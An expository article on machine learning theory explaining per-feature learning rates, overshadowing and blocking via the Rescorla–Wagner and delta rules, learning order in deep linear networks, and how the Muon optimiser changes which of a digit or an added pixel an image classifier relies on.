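# Feature-specific learning rates and cross-feature interference in neural networks

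## Features, learned values and the update rule that connects them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a class score. Training sets the parameters by gradient descent. For each example, the procedure compares the output with the desired one, computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves it slightly in that direction. The engineer sets the general scale of these changes with a single number, the step size.

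Features are properties of the input that a network can use, such as an object's colour or shape. During training, each feature acquires a value, which is the amount by which its presence raises the output. Each feature has its own learning rate. Even with a fixed step size, one feature may gain most of its value in a few hundred examples while another takes many thousands. Learning one feature can also hinder, reverse or assist the learning of another, which is called cross-feature interference.

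Both effects matter most when features that always appeared together in training appear separately. Suppose that training rewards a network for a high output on red crosses and never shows it any other object. Red and cross predict the reward equally well, so the network can put all the value on either feature, or split it between them in any proportion, without changing its training performance. A red ring and a blue cross would then be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they come from a different source or mixture than the training data. The network's outputs for them depend on how training divided the value between red and cross. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this test. They trained an agent to reach a red cross in small mazes and then offered it pairs of other objects. The agent strongly preferred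 cross-shaped objects to red ones, although nothing in its training required this preference.

### Cues that share one error

Psychologists studied the same problem in animals long before. In classical conditioning, a cue such as a light comes before an outcome such as food or a shock, and the animal comes to respond to the cue. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes experiments showing that repeated pairing of cue and outcome is not enough to produce this learning, contrary to a common view up to the late 1960s. Leon Kamin first paired a light with the outcome, then presented the light and a tone together, still followed by the outcome. Despite many pairings, the animals learned little about the tone. Kamin called this blocking. He also revived interest in overshadowing, an effect that Pavlov had described in 1927 and that needs no earlier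 training. When two new cues appear together, the animal can learn mostly about the more salient one, meaning the one it would learn about faster, other things being equal.

The usual explanation had been selective attention, on which the animal simply fails to attend to the tone. Kamin proposed instead that animals learn about an outcome only so far as it surprises them, and an outcome that the light already signals is no surprise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation, which they presented at a conference in 1969 and published in 1972:

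ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − V)

Here Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, the counterpart of a feature's value, and ΔVᵢ is its change on one trial. αᵢ is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate specific to the outcome, and λ is the greatest total strength that the outcome can support. The V inside the bracket is the sum of the strengths of all cues present on that trial, and only those cues' strengths change.

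Most of the model's explanatory power comes from summing the strengths of all the cues present. Earlier theories computed the change in a cue's strength from that cue's own current strength. Under such a rule, every cue climbs to λ regardless of the other cues present, so neither blocking nor overshadowing can occur. Rescorla and Wagner gave each cue its own learning rate but used a single error, the difference between λ and the summed strengths, to update all the cues present.

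### The same rule in a linear model

The simplest trainable network is a linear model. It has one parameter, or weight, per feature, and its output is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength with which feature i appears in the input and is zero if the feature is absent. Let y be the desired output, and let the loss, the quantity that training reduces, be half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))². Differentiating the loss with respect to wᵢ gives −(y − f(x))xᵢ, so a gradient-descent step with step size η changes the weight by

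Δwᵢ = η (y − f(x)) xᵢ

Engineers know this as the delta rule, or the Widrow–Hoff rule, after a paper of 1960. A feature's value in this model is vᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, its contribution to the output when present. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives

Δvᵢ = η xᵢ² (y − f(x))

This is the Rescorla–Wagner equation with y in place of the outcome λ, f(x) in place of the summed strength V, and ηxᵢ² in place of the cue-specific rate αᵢβ. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the equivalence in 1981. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) wrote in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* that equivalence to the Rescorla–Wagner model had become a benchmark for judging connectionist models, as psychologists then called neural networks.

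The translation also explains where a learning rate comes from, which the psychological version leaves open. In a linear model, a feature's learning rate is the step size times the square of the feature's strength in the input. Doubling a pattern's contrast therefore makes its value grow four times as fast, even though the pattern predicts the label no better than before. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) treats salience similarly in a recurrent network, one with feedback connections, that models conditioning in the brain. The simulation makes a cue more salient by multiplying its input vector by 1.2. In a linear model, that factor would raise the cue's rate by 44 per cent, and of two otherwise equal cues, the more salient would end up with about 59 per cent of the total value and the other with about 41 per cent.

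### Overshadowing and blocking, worked through

In the earlier example of red crosses, the illustrative learning rates are 0.3 for cross and 0.1 for red. Both features are present in every example, the desired output is 1, and both values start at 0. On each trial, each value grows by its learning rate times the shared error.

| Trial | Error before the update | Value of cross | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
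| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.588 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.653 | 0.218 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Each trial removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, because the two learning rates add up to 0.4. Cross always gains three quarters of the amount removed, so its value ends at 0.75 and red's at 0.25, an effect called overshadowing. The output is then 0.75 for a blue cross and 0.25 for a red ring, provided that blue and ring have no value of their own.

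If each feature had appeared by itself, both values would have reached 1, though red would have taken longer. In that case, the learning rate affects only how soon a value reaches its final level. When two features share an error, the rates also determine the final levels, because the faster feature removes most of the error before the slower one has moved far. Any two values that sum to 1 fit the data, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). But if training also includes red objects of no particular shape with a desired output of 0, only a value of 1 for cross and 0 for red fits every example, and with enough training the model reaches those values whatever the rates.

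Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the first phase of training presents colourless crosses until the value of cross is 1. When the second phase presents red crosses, the output is already 1, so the error is 0. Red has a learning rate of 0.1, but its update is that rate multiplied by the error, so its value stays at 0 however many red crosses follow.

Blocking can be partial. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) gives an exact formula for the amount of blocking under the delta rule. It defines the blocking index as the proportion of learning that a blocked cue loses relative to a control cue whose companion had no earlier training. If the blocked cue's companion had p earlier trials at rate α, the index is 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ, which is the value the companion had reached by the end of those trials. Five colourless crosses at rate 0.3 bring the value of cross to 0.83, so red loses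 83 per cent of the 0.25 it would otherwise have gained and finishes near 0.04. The index does not depend on the length of the second phase, so more red crosses will not make up the loss.

These results also hold, at least qualitatively, in more complex networks. In the 2024 recurrent model, a cue that already predicted the outcome blocked learning about a new cue. When two new cues were trained together, neither reached the associative strength it had reached alone, but their strengths summed to the full association. Classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, under which the error never quite reaches zero. In that setting, an effect related to blocking is called gradient starvation.

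### When one update moves several outputs

In the linear model above, an example does not change the weight of a feature it lacks, because xᵢ = 0 makes the update zero. Training on colourless crosses therefore leaves the weight for red unchanged. This happens because each feature has its own weight. In a deeper network, the same parameters process crosses, rings and colours, so an update that raises the output for a cross will usually change the output for other inputs too.

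The size of the disturbance takes only a few lines to derive. Write θ for all the parameters together and f(x) for the network's output on input x. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of numbers that give, for each parameter, how fast the output on x changes as that parameter changes. With squared loss, one step of gradient descent on x changes the parameters by

Δθ = η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x)

For a small step, the output on any other input x′ changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with this parameter change, that is, by the sum over all parameters of sensitivity times movement:

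Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δθ = η (y − f(x)) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The last factor is the tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). A step on x therefore changes the output at x′ by the step size η times the error on x times K(x, x′). The change at x itself is η times the error times K(x, x). For an input that shows a single feature, ηK(x, x) is the feature's learning rate, and in a linear model it reduces to the ηxᵢ² found earlier. The same kernel therefore describes both how fast a feature is learned and how learning it affects other features.

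Suppose inputs A and B each show one feature against a blank background, and the output on the blank background stays at 0, so the output on each input is the value of its feature. Let the kernel of A with itself be 1 and the kernel of A with B be 0.2. If the network trains only on A, each step changes the output on B by a fifth as much as the output on A. With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 1, the first step raises the output on A from 0 to 0.3 and the output on B from 0 to 0.06. The second step raises them to 0.51 and 0.102. As the output on A approaches 1, the output on B approaches 0.2.

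Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use this quantity to define how similar two inputs are for a given network. They measure how far the output at x′ moves when training shifts the output at x by a set amount, which gives the ratio K(x, x′)/K(x, x). They argue that comparing outputs would not work, because a network can reach the same output for different reasons. The ratio is not symmetric, although the kernel is. If B's kernel with itself were 0.5, training B to 1 would leave A at 0.4, twice the effect in the other direction. Charpiat and colleagues also break the kernel down into contributions from the network's internal units. The kernel is large when the same units are active for both inputs and push the output in the same direction. It can be negative when shared units push the output up for one input and down for the other.

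Such leakage is often useful, and a network could not generalise without it. Charpiat and colleagues began studying it because of a network that aligned satellite images with building maps. The training maps were badly aligned, but three rounds of training and realignment reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. The researchers attribute this to similar images affecting one another's outputs, which averages out the random errors in the images' labels. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) goes further by making training preserve the similarity between gradients, which forces the network to learn examples in groups.

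The figure of 0.2 for B assumes that the kernel stays fixed while A is learned. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a network of finite width, the kernel starts out random because the initial parameters are random, and it changes during training. The one-step formula still holds at each moment, but its coefficients change. Learning rates and similarities therefore depend on the network and its stage of training, whereas the salience of a cue is constant in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

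### Competition and spillover

Features can therefore interfere in two ways. Competition occurs when two features appear in the same example and are updated from the same error, so the part of the target that one already predicts leaves no error for the other to learn from. Spillover occurs when features share parameters, so an update for one also changes the output for another, even if the other is absent from the example. Competition does not require shared parameters, and a linear model with a separate weight for each feature shows it without spillover.

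Competition usually leaves a feature with less value than it would have gained alone, as when red ended at 0.25 or 0. It can also reduce the value a feature already has. If cross and red have each reached 1 in separate training and then appear together, the output is 2, the error is −1, and both values fall. At the rates used above, cross drops to 0.25 and red only to 0.75, because cross has the higher learning rate. Competition helps a feature when the other feature starts with a negative value. If cross starts at −1, perhaps because earlier training paired it with the absence of reward, the first red cross produces an error of 2 instead of 1, and red finishes at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

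The direction of spillover depends on the signs of the error and the kernel. Raising the output for A also raises the output for B if their kernel is positive, and lowers it if the kernel is negative. Lowering the output for A has the opposite effect on B. Brown and Young estimate a table of these relations for their maze agents, with each feature's learning rate on the diagonal and the spillover between pairs of features off the diagonal.

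An experimenter can separate the two by training on A alone and then testing B. Qiao analyses a schedule in which A and B first appear together and A then appears by itself. Under the delta rule, B keeps its value if the two cues have nothing in common, because the rule updates only the cues that are present, and B rises if their representations overlap. This result depends on the order of the examples. Exact least squares, which refits all past trials at once, lowers B from 0.5 to 0 because A alone now accounts for all the outcomes. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches the same solution if it cycles through both kinds of example many times. In animals, too, the later trials with A can weaken the response to B, which is one of the findings that the 1972 rule cannot reproduce.

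Most real networks will show both spillover and competition, sometimes with opposite effects. Suppose A and B have equal learning rates and a kernel of 0.2 between them, relative to 1 for each with itself, in a linear model that adds their contributions. Training A to 1 raises B to 0.2 by spillover. When the two then appear together with a desired output of 1, the model gives 1.2, and the shared error of −0.2 lowers each value by 0.1. B ends at 0.1, above the 0 of perfect blocking but well below the 0.5 it would have reached if both had started at the same value. Qiao also found competition despite overlap in trained attention layers, the parts of a language model that retrieve earlier material. In versions that store associations by the delta rule as they process input, blocking persisted up to a cosine similarity of 0.55 between the cue vectors.

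## Deep linear networks: why stronger features are learned first

In a one-layer linear model, a feature's learning rate stays constant. Adding a second layer makes the rate depend on how much the network has already learned, which is enough to make the network learn strong features early and weak ones much later. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and much of the later theory of learning order builds on their solution.

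### Two layers, separated into modes

The network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input into hidden-layer activities and W₂ turns those activities into outputs. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, so the second layer doesn't expand what the network can represent. It does change the path of training, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights.

The theory assumes whitened inputs, which means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. With squared loss, the only other fact about the data that affects training is then the input–output correlation matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the training set. Each entry of C records how strongly one output goes with one input. For small steps, averaged over the data, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

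dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)  and  dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The equations are hard to solve as they stand because every weight can affect every other. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, makes them manageable. It writes C as a sum

C = λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each v is a pattern across the inputs, each u is a pattern across the outputs, and different patterns are at right angles to one another. A pair of patterns with its number λ, the singular value, makes up a mode. The number λ is the mode's strength: it is large if inputs that match v reliably come with large outputs that match u.

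If the initial weights also line up with these patterns, so that each mode passes through its own hidden unit, the matrix equations separate into one equation per mode. Random initial weights do not line up this way, and modes can interfere at first because they use overlapping combinations of hidden units. The separated equations still describe training accurately if the initial weights are small.

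### The growth law

Take one mode of strength λ. Let a be its weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second, so that the network has learned θ = ab of the mode and the remaining error is λ − θ. Gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = b(λ − θ)  and  db/dt = a(λ − θ)

By the product rule, θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = (a² + b²)(λ − θ)

The factor a² + b² is the tangent kernel for this mode, the sum of the squared sensitivities of the output to the two weights. In a one-layer model the corresponding factor is a constant. Here it grows as the weights grow. If the layers start balanced, with a = b, they remain so, because gradient descent with small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. The factor is then 2θ, and choosing a time unit that absorbs the 2 gives

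dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, write the law in this form, along with its solution from a starting value θ₀:

θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

This is an S-shaped curve. The error term λ − θ slows learning near the end, and the factor θ slows it at the beginning. This second factor appears because the output is a product of two weights, a and b. If b is close to zero, changing a barely affects the output, so the gradient for a is tiny, and the same is true with a and b swapped. While θ is small, it grows roughly as e^(λt), so a strong mode gets through this slow start sooner.

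A mode is half learned (θ = λ/2) at t = ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ. With θ₀ = 0.01, this gives t = 1.50 for a mode of strength 4 and t = 4.60 for a mode of strength 1.

| Time | θ for the mode with λ = 4 | θ for the mode with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.481 | 0.027 |
| 1.5 | 2.011 | 0.043 |
| 2.0 | 3.528 | 0.069 |
| 3.0 | 3.990 | 0.169 |
| 4.6 | 4.000 | 0.501 |
| 7.0 | 4.000 | 0.917 |

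At t = 3, the network has learned nearly all of the strong mode and only 17 per cent of the weak one. If training stopped there, the network would behave almost as though the weak mode were not in the data. A one-layer network, by contrast, follows dθ/dt = λ − θ, so starting from zero it learns half of every mode at the same time, regardless of strength.

### Initial weights and further layers

Smaller initial weights spread the modes' learning times further apart. With θ₀ = 0.0001, the half-learning times in the example become 2.65 and 9.21. The rise from a tenth to nine tenths of full strength still takes about 4.4/λ for any sufficiently small θ₀. Very small initial weights therefore produce long periods in which little seems to happen, followed by comparatively quick transitions.

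Learning speed also depends on the balance between the layers. Without the assumption that a = b, the factor a² + b² equals √(δ² + 4θ²), where δ is the constant difference a² − b². *Get rich quick*, by Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, derives this more general law for a linear network with one hidden unit. When δ is 0, it reduces to the law above. When δ is much larger than θ, the factor is nearly constant, and the network learns like a one-layer model once the first layer's weights point in the right direction. Strong modes are then not learned sooner than weak ones. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) reaches a compatible result for inputs that all lie along one line. There, the squared learning speed is the sum of two terms, one set by the correlation between input and output and the other by the inputs and the initial weights. A feature's strength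 governs its learning speed only when the correlation term dominates, as it does when the initial weights are small.

For a balanced network with L layers, the law becomes

dθ/dt = Lθ^(2 − 2/L)(λ − θ)

With L = 1 this is the one-layer law, and with L = 2 it is the S-shaped law with its factor of 2 restored. At θ = 0.01, the multiplier in front of the error is 1 for one layer, 0.02 for two, 0.0065 for three and 0.0025 for ten. For the same starting value of θ, extra layers therefore delay the rise and make it more abrupt. The modes still do not interact, and the network still learns stronger modes first.

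### How features interfere when modes do not

Each mode in this theory has its own error and its own weights, so learning one mode does not affect the others. A mode is a direction determined by the correlations in the training data, and several features that people name, such as colour and shape, can belong to the same one. Features can therefore still affect each other, as they do in the overshadowing and blocking of the one-layer model.

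In the earlier example, the network sees only red crosses and has a single output. Red and cross never vary separately, so the data contain one direction and the network has one mode. The network learns this mode along an S-shaped curve, and the two features share its value. If cross and red have the input strengths that gave rates of 0.3 and 0.1 in the one-layer model, the first-layer weights grow along that input direction and the final values are again 0.75 for cross and 0.25 for red, so cross overshadows red within a single mode.

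Features can share modes even if they sometimes appear apart. Suppose that a network must report the colour and shape of objects, each of which is red or blue and a cross or a ring. Red and cross are scored as +1, blue and ring as −1, and each value is equally common. If the two scores agree in 90 per cent of examples, so that most red objects are crosses and most blue ones are rings, their correlation is 0.8. After whitening, the modes are the sum and difference of colour and shape, rather than colour and shape themselves. The sum has strength √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and separates red crosses from blue rings, while the difference has strength √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and separates red rings from blue crosses.

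Starting from θ₀ = 0.01, the half-learning times are 3.6 for the sum and 8.4 for the difference. At t = 6, the network's colour output is 0.96 for a red cross but only 0.25 for a red ring, because it has learned most of the sum but little of the difference. With further training, both outputs reach 1. If colour and shape were uncorrelated, the strengths would be equal, the network would learn both features at the same speed, and the two outputs would stay equal throughout training.

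### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used the same growth law to explain how a learner might acquire categories. The network receives an item's identity, such as a canary, and must produce its properties, such as that it can fly. The named properties are now outputs, but they share modes in the same way.

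A slightly enlarged version of one of their examples, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as the items, can be worked by hand. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own, since the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The strongest mode covers what all the items share, with strength √7. The next separates animals from plants, with strength √3. Two modes of strength 1 separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. From θ₀ = 0.01, the half-learning times for strengths √7, √3 and 1 are 2.1, 3.0 and 4.6, so the network learns to separate animals from plants before it learns to separate the canary from the salmon.

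The network's internal similarities change in the same order. When it has learned only the two strongest modes, its hidden-layer activities are identical for the canary and the salmon, and very different for the plants. The canary and the salmon separate when the network learns the weaker mode. Saxe and colleagues show that this order holds generally for data with a tree-like structure. In their model, properties pass down an evolutionary tree with occasional random changes. The modes of the resulting data follow the branches of the tree, and broader splits have stronger modes. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network trained on plants and animals showed the same progression.

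The network therefore learns some false things temporarily. The salmon's output for "can fly" is a sum over modes. When fully learned, the general mode contributes 0.25, the animal mode another 0.25, and the canary–salmon mode −0.5, for a correct total of 0. Because the network learns the negative contribution last, the output rises before it falls. With θ₀ = 0.01, the stages overlap and the output peaks at about 0.30. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 0.5. No training example paired the salmon with flying. The false value comes from the canary through the modes the two share, and further training removes it. In a one-layer network, all modes grow in proportion, so the output for this pair stays at 0. Saxe and colleagues compare the effect to young children's belief that worms have bones.

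They also calculated when a network can find a category at all among unrelated items and properties. Suppose that a category contains Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f properties, and that a property occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. What matters is a single quantity, the category's coherence:

[(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f/√(NₒN_f)

The network learns a category only if its coherence exceeds 1, and it learns the category better as coherence rises further. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, just above the threshold. A category's strength therefore depends on how many items and properties it includes, as well as on how reliably they go together.

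The network learns the modes with the largest singular values first, and these do not always correspond to broad categories. If intermediate categories in the data, such as birds and fish, differ sharply enough from each other, the distinctions between them have the largest singular values and the network learns them first. The same can happen at the finest level.

### Fast features that overfit before slow ones fit

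Differences in how strongly features appear in the input also affect the order in which they are learned, and whitening removes these differences. In the one-layer rule, a feature's learning rate is proportional to the square of its strength in the input, so without whitening, even a one-layer model can learn features at very different speeds. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model to explain epoch-wise double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again during training.

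In their model, a linear "teacher" produces noisy labels from hidden variables. A one-layer "student" learns from a limited number of examples, but it receives the variables only after a fixed matrix has enlarged some directions and shrunk others. In the main example, the enlarged directions are 100 times as strong as the others. Pezeshki and colleagues describe the features along them as 100 times faster to learn, but their formula multiplies training time by the square of the strength, which makes the ratio 10,000.

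They write the student's expected error on new data as

½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the student's weights agree with the teacher's and Q measures how large the student's weights are, after allowing for the enlargement. Early in training, the fast features raise R and the error falls. The same weights then continue to grow as they fit noise and accidents of the particular training set, so Q rises with no matching gain in R, and the error increases. Much later the slow features begin to agree with the teacher, R rises again, and the error comes down a second time. Training on the fast features alone gives only the first fall and the rise.

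Pezeshki and colleagues compared the linear model with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained for 1,000 passes through a set of small photographs with 15 per cent of the labels assigned at random. They varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a weak penalty, both models showed double descent. With an intermediate penalty, error fell and rose only once, which happens in the linear model because the penalty keeps the slow features from developing. A strong penalty also limited overfitting of the fast features. The two models' error curves had similar shapes, but other mechanisms could produce such shapes in a deep classifier. In practice, early stopping, which ends training when error on new data starts to rise, can leave a network with only its fast features.

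### Stages in nonlinear networks

The point θ = 0 is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. A network that starts near a saddle learns slowly until its parameters move away from it. In a linear network whose modes have well-separated strengths, training passes near a series of saddles and learns one mode as it moves from each to the next. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

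Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, ask how much of this depends on linearity. They start from the fact that a wide network contains the resting points of narrower ones. If a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, a wider network can reproduce that solution, for instance by setting the weights of its extra units to zero, and the gradient there is still zero. But this point is usually a saddle for the wider network, because an additional unit could reduce the loss. Training can therefore proceed by adding one effective unit at a time. In their account, simple solutions are those that need few units. This means few modes in a linear network, and few kinks in the function for a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In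 convolutional networks it means few kernels, the small filters they slide across an image, and in attention models it means few attention heads, which each pick out and combine parts of the input.

The order in which features are learned can have different causes. In two-layer linear networks, as above, the stages separate because the features differ in strength in the data. In networks whose units respond quadratically to their own weights, which include a simplified form of attention, the stages separate because the initial weights differ. A toy model of the early growth in these networks is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller has only reached 0.08.

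Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by giving all modes the same strength. The linear network then had only its initial plateau and learned all the modes together, while the attention model still learned in stages. Adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because having more random starting values makes the gaps between those values smaller. Widening the linear network made little difference. So a feature that an attention model learns early is not necessarily a stronger one in the data.

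The theory also has clear exceptions. Stages appear only if training starts close to weights that make the wide network behave like a narrower one, and large random initial weights almost never meet this condition. Large weights can still lead to stages in a linear network if they are nearly confined to fewer directions than the task has modes, even though they are far from any saddle. Networks with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones, start out like linear networks but may not pass near the later saddles. In the 2013 work, a tanh network did learn much as the linear theory predicts, though Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this probably depends on the problem. The optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified form of the optimiser Muon follows a different growth law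 and learns modes together, although Jacobs and Burkholz find that noise from small batches restores an order of learning.

The evidence is less complete for deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded resting points exist at any depth, but they analyze the path between them only for two layers and rely on simulations and a conjecture beyond that. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that, along the best route away from zero weights, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times every other, a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer. Deeper layers therefore begin close to a single direction. Training may then visit further saddles in order, but this has not been proved.

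### Simple statistics first, or common patterns first?

Researchers have found a similar order in practical networks by studying statistics of the data instead of modes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues review this work in *Position* (2026). Refinetti and colleagues reported in 2023 that classifiers first use differences between the average inputs of the classes, then covariances, which describe how pairs of input values vary together, and only later relations among three or more values. Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to real data in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). During training, loss on inputs that preserve only the simpler statistics falls while the network relies on those statistics and rises once it depends on more complex ones.

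Language models show a comparable progression. Their predictions first follow the overall frequencies of words, then the frequencies of pairs, then of triples. This order holds across model sizes and architectures. The behavior of OpenFold, a protein model, more closely matches the linear theory. Early in training, its predictions are approximately the final three-dimensional structures flattened onto fewer dimensions, keeping the directions of greatest variation. Biderman and colleagues note that it is still unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, accounts for this.

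They also raise an objection that applies to all of these results. Networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, regardless of simplicity, and simple patterns may be more frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. For example, word pairs recur far more often than particular long phrases, so a network that learned patterns only in order of frequency would also learn the pairs first.

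The objection is largely correct in the linear theory. A mode's strength is an average over the training data, so a pattern that appears in twice as many examples contributes twice as much to the correlation, other things being equal. Broad categories are learned first only when they have larger singular values, and the theory predicts no order among modes of equal strength. Frequency is not a complete explanation for other architectures, since the simplified attention model of Zhang and colleagues still added heads one at a time when the strengths were equal. But that result concerns the number of heads in use and does not establish that the image and language results have the same cause. Separating the explanations for the image and language results would require training data in which a simple pattern and a complex one occur equally often and predict the output equally well.

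## A digit and a pixel: the optimiser changes which feature is learned faster

The growth laws for deep linear networks assume that each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. This holds for plain gradient descent and, on average, for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Many engineers use optimisers that reshape the gradient before applying it. One of these, Muon, appeared in 2024 and spread quickly because it trains networks faster. DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon also changes how fast features are learned relative to one another, and in simple networks it can reverse which feature is learned faster.

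### What Muon does to a gradient

Singular value decomposition splits a layer's gradient matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with a singular value. Gradient descent moves the weights along each pair by a distance proportional to the pair's singular value. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 3 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights 300 times as far along the first pair as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

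Muon applies this operation to a running average of recent gradients and approximates the decomposition because computing it exactly at every step would be too slow. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no running average.

Take one mode of a two-layer linear network, with weights a and b, strength λ and learned amount θ = ab. Under gradient descent, a strong mode has a larger gradient and so grows faster. Spectral descent discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction:

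da/dt = sign(λ − θ)  and  db/dt = sign(λ − θ)

The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 at zero. If the layers are balanced, a and b both equal √θ, and the product rule gives dθ/dt = 2√θ · sign(λ − θ). Absorbing the 2 into the unit of time, as before, leaves the law that Jacobs and Burkholz give for full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data:

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ)

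The strength λ now determines only where growth stops. Until then, √θ increases at a constant speed of ½ for every mode. From θ = 0.01, the half-learning times are about 2.63 for λ = 4 and 1.21 for λ = 1, so the weaker mode is half learned first. This reverses the order under gradient descent, where the times were 1.50 and 4.60, although the time units of the two optimisers are not comparable. At t = 1.8 both modes have reached θ = 1, so the weak mode is fully learned and the strong one is a quarter learned.

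The long initial delays also disappear. Starting from θ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01 raises the two half-learning times only to 2.81 and 1.39. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) proved that extra layers bring the modes' learning times closer together. With L layers and very small initial weights, the time to learn a mode completely is proportional to λ^(1/L), where λ is the mode's strength. A mode of strength 4 therefore takes four times as long as a mode of strength 1 in a one-layer network, twice as long with two layers and only 1.15 times as long with ten.

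Muon equalises modes, but several features can share a mode. In the earlier example, red and cross share one, so the gradient has only one non-zero singular value. Muon sets that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction, so cross still ends with a value of 0.75 and red with 0.25.

### The digit and the pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same contrast in a nonlinear image classifier. They added one bright pixel to each training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a different position for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit's shape and the pixel's position predicted the label equally well, so the network could use either.

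They trained a small convolutional network on these images in batches of 64, choosing the best step size for each optimiser, and evaluated it on four test sets.

| Test set | Images | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Digit with its usual pixel | The digit, which the pixel also indicates |
| Digit only | Digit with no added pixel | The digit |
| Misaligned, scored by digit | Digit with another digit's pixel, such as a 3 with the pixel for 2 | The digit (3) |
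| Misaligned, scored by pixel | The same images | The label that the pixel indicates (2) |

No answer can be correct on both misaligned sets, so the two accuracies show which feature controls the output.

With SGD, accuracy on the standard and digit-only sets rose together and diverged only when digit-only accuracy peaked. With Muon, they diverged earlier, so the network already depended partly on the pixel when its digit-only accuracy peaked. By the end of training, the SGD network classified more of the misaligned images by digit than by pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. The SGD result held when training ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 10.

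Each network retained the feature it relied on less. A linear classifier fitted to its last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel throughout training. Accuracy by digit fell because the pixel gained influence on the output.

Dragutinović and colleagues compared these results with the growth laws by giving each feature a hypothetical strength that grows like a mode and converting the two strengths into shares of influence. The resulting curves resemble the measured accuracies for both optimisers, but only qualitatively, because the strengths were assumed rather than measured. In the linear theory, both optimisers eventually learn every mode completely and reach the same solution. In the image classifier, the difference between them could last because the training data fitted a digit rule and a pixel rule equally well, just as red crosses fit any division of value between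 red and cross.

SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. Brightening the pixel makes it faster to learn but no more informative. Once the pixel is the stronger feature, SGD learns it first, while Muon learns the digit alongside it. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same reversal when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images had the pixel. In that version all the optimisers were almost perfect on digits alone, and they differed on the misaligned images.

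### Do equal learning speeds protect against shortcuts?

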